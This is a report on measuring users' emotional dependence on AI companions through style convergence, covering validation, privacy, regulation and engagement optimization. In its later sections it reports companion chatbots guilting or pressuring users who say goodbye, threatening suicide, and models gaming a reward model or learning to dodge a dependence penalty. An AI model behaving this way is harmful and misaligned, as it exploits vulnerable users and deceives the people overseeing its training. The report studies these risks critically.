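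Participants would fill in a questionnaire on dependence at the start and again every few months. Clinicians could also interview some of them without seeing their logs or scores. A scale that separates practical dependency from relational dependency, such as the LLM-D12, would suit the study better than one that doesn't. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compares existing scales with young adults' own reports of being dependent on AI. Reliance was the most prominent theme among the items that differed significantly. One item about feeling anxious or upset without chatbots pointed to emotional effects, but very few of the paper's participants used chatbots for companionship. A student who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline might agree with that item.

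Before they see the results, the researchers should publish their exact measure, including the word categories, the sample of assistant prose, the minimum amount of text, the treatment of pasted passages and the threshold. Chen and colleagues drew two random samples of messages and found the same trend significant in only one, so a team that chose its measure afterwards could easily find what it hoped for. The researchers should also state in advance whether they expect dependence to raise or lower the matching score, because there are reasons to expect either. They could use half of the participants to set the threshold and not look at the other half's data until the final test.

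That test should measure whether convergence improves predictions based on data the company already has. Using hours of use, content flags and the first questionnaire, the researchers could list the 100 users most likely to be dependent six months later. They would then add the convergence score and make a new list of 100. If 30 people on the first list and 31 on the second became dependent, the score would not be worth having, even if a very large sample made the improvement statistically significant. People who spend all day coding with an assistant would be a useful check, because they read a lot of its prose for reasons unrelated to emotion. If the score flagged them as often as heavy companion users, it would mostly be measuring exposure to the assistant's prose.

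The study should also report wrong flags separately for each group at risk of them. With 1,000 non-dependent second-language writers, for instance, researchers could estimate a wrong-flag rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

Some uncertainty would remain even then, because experts disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a person is dependent is a different task, but it is probably no easier.

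### Uses that tolerate mistakes

Some responses do little harm if the monitor flags the wrong user. In OpenAI's example, the model replies to a user who prefers AIs to people by thanking them, encouraging contact with others and asking what makes these conversations feel easier. A user who isn't dependent could read that reply without being much bothered. OpenAI can also check how well its models respond without deciding which users are dependent. It estimated that an update had led to about 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance.

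A company can also use noisy scores to compare two versions of an assistant. If it assigns users to the versions at random, the errors in individual scores largely cancel out in the averages. The number of users it needs for each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual 5% significance level, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.1, this gives about 1,570 users per version. It is therefore fairly easy to detect a difference between groups, even one half the size of the one that was almost useless for judging an individual.

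However, an average can hide a large change in a few people. If a new version moved 1% of users by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the company would need about 157,000 users per version to detect it. Comparing the share of flagged users also requires large samples. If the new version doubled the rate of dependence from 0.15% to 0.3%, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would need about 130,000 users per version to detect the change, or about 1.3 million with 90% specificity. The largest companies have that many users, but most makers of companion apps probably don't.

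Errors cancel only if they are equally common with both versions. A more playful assistant might prompt more role-play, which would increase the number of flags without making anyone more dependent. An assistant that says "we" more often might lead its users to do the same. The company could guard against this by sending a short dependence questionnaire to a random sample of each version's users and checking whether the answers differ in the same direction as the flags.

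## What does monitoring cost in privacy, and what does the law say?

A company can compare two versions of an assistant using averages, but to notice a change in one user, it has to keep a record of that user for months. The record doesn't have to include any conversations. For the monthly comparison with a fixed sample of assistant prose, the company could store about ten function-word rates, the number of words used to calculate them, and an estimate of how much of the assistant's prose the user had read, or about 144 numbers a year.

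The company still has to process the text before deleting it, and the record has to stay linked to one account. That record will have gaps if the user chats in a temporary mode, and it will mix two people's styles if she shares the account with her husband.

### What function words can reveal

Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from monthly word counts, but the counts can help identify who wrote it. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequency of ordinary words such as "upon" to work out who wrote twelve disputed Federalist Papers, political essays from the 1780s. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever used it. The evidence pointed to Madison for all twelve.

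Mosteller and Wallace mainly had to choose between two men. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a program could pick the author of anonymous blog posts out of 100,000 candidates. The program named the right person in over 20% of cases. When it was allowed to give no answer, over 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only about half as many authors. It used over a thousand features of each text, so ten function-word rates would identify far fewer people.

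How many fewer depends on how stable a person's rates are. Let r be the correlation between users' rates for one category in two different months. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the information that one month's rate gives about whose rate it is in the other month is, in bits:

−½ × log₂(1 − r²)

With r = .80, each category gives 0.74 bits. Ten unrelated categories would give 7.4 bits, enough to narrow a million candidates to about 6,000. With r = .95, they would give 16.8 bits, enough to narrow the million to about nine. Real categories overlap, so these figures overstate the risk, but anyone who obtained the counts might also know the user's country and usual hours, which would narrow the candidates further. Zhu and colleagues found stable phrasing habits in WildChat, which suggests that r would not be low.

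The company already knows whose account it is, so identifying users from their word counts is a concern mostly when the counts leave the company or when a user has tried to keep parts of their life on separate accounts. For example, a man might discuss his job on one account and his drinking on another. If the two word profiles are nearly the same, someone with access to both could link the accounts.

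Function words also give weak evidence about personality and health. In *Personality in 100,000 Words* (2010), Tal Yarkoni compared bloggers' word use with their personality scores and found that most correlations for individual word categories were below about .2. The correlation between depression and the use of "I" is no stronger than that.

The full text reveals much more. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied 683 hospital patients who had shared their posts and records. Using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, a model ranked a patient with depression above one without it 69% of the time. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments, with a best accuracy of about 85%. Many of the clues were in the content,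 such as a local expression that points to one city, and word counts would not preserve them.

Deleting the text improves privacy. But the company would also store what it concluded from the counts, and a label such as "probably dependent" is more sensitive than a pronoun rate. An insurer or divorce lawyer who saw the label probably wouldn't ask how often such labels are wrong.

### Inferring what a user has not said

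A content-based detector classifies something the user chose to write, although she may not have expected that. A convergence score would be a guess about her feelings based on writing habits she can't easily observe. The woman who asked for help with sleep told the assistant about her nights and her job, but not that she was becoming attached to it, and she may not have thought so herself.

Friends and therapists draw such conclusions all the time, and the assistant already has to process every word to answer the woman. But unlike a friend's hunch, a score leaves a record that an employee could look up or a court could demand. She may also never learn that she has a score, whereas she can answer a friend who asks if she is all right. The intrusion would be much smaller if she had asked for the score and only she could see it.

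People may also hold back when they know someone is watching. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk with a virtual interviewer. Some believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. The first group reported less fear of disclosing personal things, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. If people confide in assistants partly because no human is listening, telling them that staff may review their conversations could make them less willing to confide.

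Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Both studies suggest that known monitoring would change what some users write, although reading about terrorism is very different from telling a chatbot about a marriage, and people probably fear a government more than an app. The users with the most to hide might write more guardedly or move to an app without a monitor. The company would then see fewer flags even though dependence had not fallen.

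### Who learns what

How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends more on where the company scores the text and who sees the results than on whether it measures style or content.

| Design | What the company keeps | Who could learn about one user | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring on the user's device | No score | The user | Private feedback |
| Counts without stored text | Monthly rates for each account | Anyone with access to the database | Tracking individual change |
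| Aggregate analysis | Totals for large groups | Nobody, if the groups are large enough | Comparing versions of an assistant |
| Donated logs | Nothing new | Researchers | Testing whether a measure works |
| Flags with staff review | Scores and conversations | Reviewers, and perhaps relatives | Contacting individuals |

Counting words takes so little computing that a user's phone could do it. Most assistants run on company servers, so the company would still receive the conversations, but it wouldn't receive the conclusion about the user's feelings. The drawbacks are that someone who uses both a phone and a laptop would have an incomplete history on each, and that someone who doesn't want to know the result can ignore it.

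Aggregate analysis can also reveal little about individuals. Phang and colleagues did not read the ChatGPT conversations they studied, although their classifiers processed each one. For more protection, a company can add random noise to the totals it releases, a technique called differential privacy. In a standard version for counts, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4 users. That much noise would barely affect a total of 1,500 flagged users in a million, but it would make a count of two in a group of 20 almost meaningless. Each further release about the same people weakens the protection, so the company would have to limit the number of releases.

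Staff review is the most intrusive design, and inaccurate flags expose more users to it. In the earlier example with 99% specificity, reviewers would open the conversations of nearly 10,000 users who were not dependent to find 1,200 who were. Removing the text would protect those users' privacy, but reviewers could not then see why the monitor had flagged anyone. This is a reason to reserve staff review for signs of immediate danger, when a single message may be enough to justify it.

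Researchers need real conversations to test any of these designs, and the study of companion users shows how to obtain them carefully. Nguyen and colleagues used chats that participants had agreed to donate, under an ethics protocol that also covered later studies and the publication of excerpts. They ran every model on their own computers, so no outside AI company received the conversations. In the paper, they identified participants only by code and lightly paraphrased quotations to make them harder to trace. They write that consent does not end a researcher's ethical responsibility for such data.

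These safeguards have limits. Character.AI and Replika already had the conversations, so running the models locally only prevented further copies. The man who told his chatbot about his wife's affair could not consent for her. Many people in the original survey donated nothing, and some sent only screenshots, which let them choose what to reveal. Paraphrasing also changes function words, so if a study of convergence paraphrased its quotations, others could not use them to check its counts. It could publish the counts instead, but those can help identify people.

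### European rules on health data and emotion recognition

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), function-word counts linked to an account are personal data. Using them to evaluate a person's behaviour or health is "profiling" under Article 4. A company may profile users if it has a legal basis and tells them. But Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, including mental health, unless an exception applies, and the obvious one for a companion app is the user's explicit consent.

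Whether a dependence score is health data is debatable. Emotional dependence on AI is not an established diagnosis, and a company could argue that the score describes a habit. But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the category broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else. A score designed to find users whose well-being is at risk seems at least as closely related to health as such an order. A cautious company would treat the score as health data, even if it treated the bare counts as ordinary personal data.

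Consent is hard to rely on because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and easy to withdraw. Someone who can't bear to lose an AI companion may agree to anything to keep it, so a company that made monitoring a condition of access would have a weak claim that consent was freely given. If monitoring is optional, the people it is meant to find may decline. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent.

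Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A reminder to take a break probably has no such effect, but cutting a user off from a long-term AI companion might. The company could have an employee make the decision instead, but the employee would have to consider the case properly, which probably means reading the user's conversations and could therefore reduce her privacy further.

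The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which Article 3 defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as faces and fingerprints. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) state that inferring emotions from written text does not use biometric data, while inferring them from the way someone types does. A monitor that counts pronouns in typed messages is therefore probably outside the definition, but one that also measured typing rhythm, or tone of voice in spoken conversations, could fall within it.

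It is unclear whether writing style falls under the definition. The Commission's example concerns the tone of an article, not a months-long profile of one person, and its guidelines are not binding. If style is distinctive enough to identify someone, a lawyer could argue that it is a behavioural characteristic like a gait or a signature. It is also unclear whether dependence counts as either an emotion or an intention. If a monitor met the definition, the Act would ban it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the company would have to tell users about it, and the Act lists such systems as high-risk.

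The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking with an AI. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that this duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The duty does not require companies to assess the user.

### China's duty to notice dependence

Of the laws discussed here, China's come closest to requiring a dependence monitor. In December 2025 the government published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and interact with users emotionally (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 11 of the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.

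The final Measures, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, no longer contain that sentence. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, shows which duties remain:

- Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
- Article 10 requires providers to be able to give warnings about excessive dependence. They may not make dependence or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service.
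- Article 13 requires them to identify safety risks to users promptly, while protecting privacy. If a user's life is in danger, they must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Article 18 applies when a provider discovers that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction. It must then remind the user, in a pop-up or another conspicuous way, that the content comes from an AI.

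The final text still seems to require detection, since a provider can hardly warn about excessive dependence without some way of noticing it. The text doesn't define "excessive" or specify a method, so a company could count hours, run a content classifier or ask users instead of measuring their linguistic style. The required response is also mild, since a wrongly flagged user would only see a notice that she is talking to an AI.

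The translated text of China's AI companion rules requires a reminder for every user after each two hours of continuous use, as a duty separate from responding to signs of dependence. A provider only needs to measure time to comply with it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the reminder among the responses to signs of dependence.

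The final rules also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user announced a suicide attempt. They call instead for "necessary measures", such as offering help. This could mean that fewer employees read conversations, although the duty to contact a relative means that someone else still learns of the crisis.

Article 16 requires providers to encrypt conversations and control access to them. Providers may not give conversations to third parties without the user's clear consent unless a law provides otherwise. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories. The draft also required separate consent before a provider trained models on any interaction data, but the final version requires it only for sensitive personal information. The fines are low for a large company. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation,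 and can reach 200,000 yuan when a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

The Measures do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants or educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction. A general assistant is a borderline case, because one person may use it for spreadsheets and another for companionship every night. Its provider might have to examine how people use it to know whether the Measures apply.

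### California and New York

US state laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts but not dependence. California's SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) allows a company to offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect suicidal thoughts. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, and the reports may not contain personal information about users.

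The evidence requirement would be hard for a convergence score to meet if a similar rule applied to dependence. SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

A second California law, SB 1119, covers children under 18, and most of it takes effect in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. It also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change those limits. A company can comply with these rules by changing the chatbot and tracking how long children use it, without estimating how attached any child is.

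The law requires a company to act on an individual child's case when it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the company must then alert parents, but the statute lets it connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. The company must also tell children with linked accounts that their parents may hear about signs of risk. This is fair to the children, but it may lead some to stop mentioning self-harm.

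New York has had a companion law since 2025. WSKG (2025) reported that its requirement to tell users that the companion is not human would take effect after 180 days. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that the reminders recur every three hours for users of all ages, and that every companion law enacted by the states it tracked requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts.

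A stricter New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars companion chatbots from using a dozen features with children, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). One of these is building emotional dependency, according to *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000. Washington's law similarly covers outputs designed to promote emotional dependence in minors, according to Mondaq. Oregon's requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*).

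These bans apply to what the chatbot does, so a company can test compliance by examining the chatbot's messages or comparing groups of users. The bans may even discourage companies from scoring individual users, because if a company recorded that 3,000 teenagers were becoming dependent and did nothing, the record could be used against it in court. This is a practical concern, since Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to children and deception of adults.

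### When detection and privacy rules conflict

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must detect | Limits on data or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | Nothing specific | Explicit consent or another exception for health data |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Nothing about dependence | Rules on emotion recognition, probably not for typed text |
| China's Measures | In force | Dependence and danger to users | Encryption, deletion, limits on sharing |
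| California SB 243 | In force | Suicidal thoughts | No personal information in reports |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly from July 2027 | Imminent self-harm by a child | Limits on memory and use of children's data |
| New York, 2025 law | In force | Suicidal thoughts | – |
| New York, 2026 law | From January 2027 | Whether a user is a minor | Deletion of age data |

A companion app that operates in both China and Europe faces the clearest conflict. In China, it needs a way to recognise excessive dependence. In Europe, the same program could involve processing health data, so the company would probably need each user's explicit consent. It could instead switch off individual scoring in Europe and remind everyone to take a break after two hours, which would reveal nothing about anyone's feelings.

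China's rules can also conflict with each other. Suppose a user deletes three months of chats. If the provider also deletes the word counts it calculated from them, it loses the baseline it would need to notice a change. But if it keeps the counts, she has deleted less than she probably thinks. The Measures give users control over chat records and other past "interaction data", but do not specify whether this includes numbers calculated from them.

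Age checks create a smaller version of the same problem. New York's new law requires companies to work out which users are minors so that they can protect them. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer at least one method that does not need a government ID and must delete the age data after the check. California lets companies skip the check if they give all users most of the protections for children.

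California's rules for children are harder to reconcile with a convergence monitor. SB 1119 requires companies to turn off "persistent conversational memory" (a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones) by default. Users aged 16 or 17 can still reopen old chats, as long as the company does not use the stored conversations to build "durable profiles" of them. A six-month record of a teenager's pronoun use looks very much like a durable profile.

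The company could argue that its monitor is not memory because it never feeds anything back into the conversation, or that the monitor falls under an exception for information necessary to keep a child safe. The second argument would require evidence that monitoring convergence helps protect children, which nobody has. The law also limits the use of children's personal information to necessary purposes, such as providing the service they asked for.

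However, if a company has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep any conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. It therefore has to store the most sensitive conversations the longest, and it may not delete the child's account during that time.

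## Could the measure be used to increase engagement?

A company that records each user's style to detect dependence could also use the record for engagement optimization, which means tuning a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Emotionally dependent users have trouble stopping, almost by definition, so a score that predicted dependence should also predict who will come back.

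Suppose the score suggests that the woman who couldn't sleep is growing attached to her assistant. The company could use this, for example, by never offering her a discount, since she will probably renew at full price. It could also test two versions of the assistant and release the one that raised users' average score. Or it could train the next model to write replies that raise the score, which could make the assistant clingier without anyone deciding what it should say.

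It is unknown whether users whose language converges on an assistant's are more likely to keep using it. The best-known finding on style matching concerns a similar outcome in couples. Those who matched more were more likely to still be together three months later, but the finding is based on 86 couples.

A convergence score far too weak to justify contacting a user about her well-being could still make a company money, because errors matter much less in commercial uses. Suppose half of an app's subscribers renew, and those who renew score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than those who don't. About 54% of the upper half of scorers would renew, compared with 46% of the lower half. This difference is almost useless for predicting what one subscriber will do, but the company could use it to offer discounts only to the lower half. When it guessed wrong, it would only lose a subscription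 or waste a discount.

### Raising the score by copying the user

Language style matching (LSM) would be a poor target for increasing engagement because the assistant can raise it by changing only its own writing. A model trained to maximise LSM would therefore learn to copy the user's style, whether or not she liked it.

The company could raise LSM without training a model by having the assistant draft four replies to each message and sending the one with the highest score. If the drafts' scores had a standard deviation of .05, the chosen reply would score about .05 higher than the average draft, which is as large as the difference between real and pseudo pairs in the Hungarian bargaining game. Matching users' style might not increase engagement, though, since users of Brandt and Wang's imitating chatbot were less satisfied than users of one with a fixed style.

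A monthly comparison with a fixed sample of the assistant's prose is harder to game, because only the user's writing can change the score. But it could do more damage than LSM as a training target, because the assistant would have to change what the user writes to raise the score. The easiest way would probably be to keep her reading, since exposure alone should bring her style somewhat closer to the assistant's. The assistant could also ask her fewer questions about herself. She would then write "I" less often, which would raise the score even though she was confiding in the assistant less.

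### What companies already optimize

Companies have optimized chatbots for engagement using more direct signals than style. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this with an early companion chatbot. The researchers trained a second, smaller model on past conversations to predict whether a reply would keep the user chatting. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and sent the one the smaller model scored highest. The largest reported increase in average conversation length was 70%.

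The researchers assigned users at random to chatbots with and without this picker, so the picker caused the gains. In one test, they compared three pickers over 30 days, each trained to predict something different. The table gives the change relative to no picker.

| What the picker predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
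| The user doesn't ask for another version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reply picker that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing users back, so two ordinary measures of engagement can favour different replies. Irvine and colleagues did not measure dependence, and some users may have returned simply because they liked the better replies. Parts of their paper are also unfinished, with an X where several numbers should be.

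Meta has tested a system closer to what a company might do with a convergence score. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a simple signal of satisfaction that correlated with retention, which is hard to predict from individual replies. They chose the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, even after adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on the first day, but this is only a correlation.

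Han and colleagues then trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at .95 with the actual change in hearts, so the team recommended using them to hold back any version that would get fewer. They also used predicted hearts as a training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a randomized test, the strongest heart reward increased hearts by 28% compared with the version without one. That version's tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the team pushed too hard for hearts, the model began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

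The extra hearts may have done little for retention. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. But users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase is less than 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, an increase of that size would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The warmer tone could affect retention in other ways, but a company that optimizes a proxy for attachment may mostly raise the proxy without increasing attachment much.

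Another Meta team optimized engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained reviewers ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also used predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

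Version 12 was the exception. The scoring model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, when 50–65% was typical, but usage was 2.9% lower among people who used the characters. On internal test conversations, the rate was only 43.7%. The team now treats such a gap between the two rates as a sign that a model has learned to exploit the scoring model.

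None of these three papers lists style matching among its user signals. Nie and colleagues even try to stop their scoring models from rewarding surface features such as length and emoji. A company that can see whether people keep chatting has little reason to measure style matching. Companies would be more tempted to use it if researchers showed that convergence was a good sign of dependence, because the score would then identify the users who find it hardest to leave.

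### Holding on to users who want to leave

Chatbots can also keep users in a conversation without any score. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of 1,200 short conversations, and the real apps replied. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user, for example by asking "You're leaving already?" The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this in 200 replies, so companion apps can evidently work without these tactics. The test could not establish whether the other companies had designed this behaviour or their models had learned it from training text.

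Manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking, at least briefly. In a randomized experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a custom companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral answer sent an average of 0.23 further messages and left after 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the effect, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving.

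In a second experiment, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so a company could use it on all users, whether or not they were attached to the companion. In another experiment, people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral reply, 70 for a companion that pleaded and 74 for one that pretended to grab the user's arm, but only 43 for the curiosity message. Fear of losing customers might therefore discourage companies from using the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

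Other tactics depend on a longer relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions kept asking follow-up questions and asked for reassurance that the user really loved them. Human partners eventually get tired or irritated, as Augustin and colleagues point out, but a chatbot can go on asking indefinitely. One companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up.

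Some of this behaviour also made money. One woman's companion would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, so she had to pay for more. Another participant's companion claimed to be autistic like him and to have had similar trouble with its family. He said being able to relate in this way helped his mental health and made the $40 he paid worthwhile. The similarity he valued was in their life stories rather than their function words.

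Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. Their interviews vividly describe how this feels to users, but they can't establish that the companies intended to exploit that impulse or that doing so increased use. Chen and Hiniker also contacted people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and those relationships may have been unusually intense.

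Romance was also associated with longer conversations in the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm. Augustin and colleagues cite these logs in their account of delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label every message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as many messages, on average, as it did after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the conversation continued for over 50% more.

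The result mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The analysis compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, and a message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has ten, whatever they contain. The result therefore doesn't show that romance kept these people talking, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The distinction may not matter at first for engagement training, because a model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue, like the one at Chai, could learn to favour romantic replies even if they had never prolonged a conversation.

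### Using the score to reduce dependence

A company that tracks only engagement can't tell satisfied users from dependent ones, because both send more messages. This is the best argument for measuring dependence. If a new version increases use by 5%, the company needs some measure of dependence to find out whether part of the increase comes from people who are struggling to stop.

The company could also count dependence against a reply in training. In the simplest version, the system prefers the reply with the highest value of:

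engagement − λ × dependence

Here λ sets how much dependence is subtracted from engagement. Suppose a pleading goodbye scores .60 for engagement and .30 for dependence, while a friendly one scores .50 and .10. If λ is 0, the pleading goodbye scores higher overall, .60 to .50. If λ is 1, the friendly one scores higher, .40 to .30. If λ is negative, dependence raises the score, so the same program can be used to protect users or exploit them, depending on the value of λ.

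Balancing goals in this way does not always protect the weaker one. Han and colleagues also trained a version with a third of the heart reward. It got 9.7% more hearts than the version without the reward and lost less helpfulness than the more extreme version. But its safety score fell about as much as the more extreme version's, even though safety was one of the rewards.

The assistant could also learn to evade a penalty. If the company penalised LSM, the assistant could write less like the user without making her any less attached. If the penalty came from a content-based detector, the assistant might learn to change the subject whenever a user began to say she had nobody else to talk to, which would make the company less likely to discover her dependence without reducing it.

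It would probably be safer to penalise what the assistant does, such as pleading with someone who is trying to leave. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users leave and adjust to each user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, so this kind of matching could be a safeguard. The company could then check whether the changes had helped by using dependence scores that were not used in training.

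### Would safeguards work?

Scoring on the user's own device would be the surest way to prevent misuse, but the company then couldn't use the scores to compare versions. If the company keeps the scores, it could withhold them from the teams responsible for growth, so marketing staff couldn't look up the most attached users. But the safety team would still have to tell the product team which versions are causing trouble, and its objections would also reveal what makes users attached. Style scores are especially hard to restrict because any engineer with access to the conversations could write a program to recalculate them, so the company would have to restrict access to the conversations too.

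If a company put limits on the score's use in writing, misuse would breach its own rules, and China's Measures already forbid providers from making dependence a goal. But a policy that allowed staff to use dependence scores for "improving user satisfaction" could permit much of what it was meant to prevent. Han and colleagues, for example, treat hearts as a stand-in for user satisfaction, and chose them partly because they were associated with retention. A list of banned uses, such as setting prices, timing notifications and answering goodbyes, would be harder to evade, though someone would still have to check that staff followed it.

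Outsiders can check some of this without the company's help. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 conversations per app, and finding no manipulative replies in 200 means the true rate is probably below 1.5%. However, they used new accounts or fresh conversations and said goodbye after four exchanges. A company that targeted only its most attached users would pass such an audit, because a new account has no history to score. To detect this, auditors would need internal records of which employees and programs had used the scores.

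Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. This would help outsiders find harm that a company had missed or ignored, but not determine whether anyone had used a score for marketing. Auditors would also have to check their own tools. When Moore and colleagues tested their labelling system on 280 randomly chosen messages, human reviewers agreed with only 19 of the 49 positive labels.

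Publishing group results would make it easier to notice when a company releases a version that raises both use and dependence. Moore and colleagues want companies to commit to publishing their safety results whatever the outcome. A company could still choose a measure that makes it look good. For example, it could lower its average LSM by making the assistant write less like its users. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, so the company should also publish how many users score high on a dependence questionnaire.

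A ban on training with the score would do the most to keep it informative, because the assistant could not learn to manipulate it. But a company could unintentionally undermine the ban. If it tests eight versions, releases the one with the best score and builds the next eight from that one, it is still optimizing the score. Chance would also make the chosen version look better than it is. Even if all eight were equally good, the best score would typically be about 1.4 standard errors better than average. The company should therefore test the chosen version again on new users, with a questionnaire it did not use to choose that version.

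The ban would also have to cover signals closely related to the score. A model rewarded whenever the user keeps chatting may learn to encourage dependence even if the company has never measured it.
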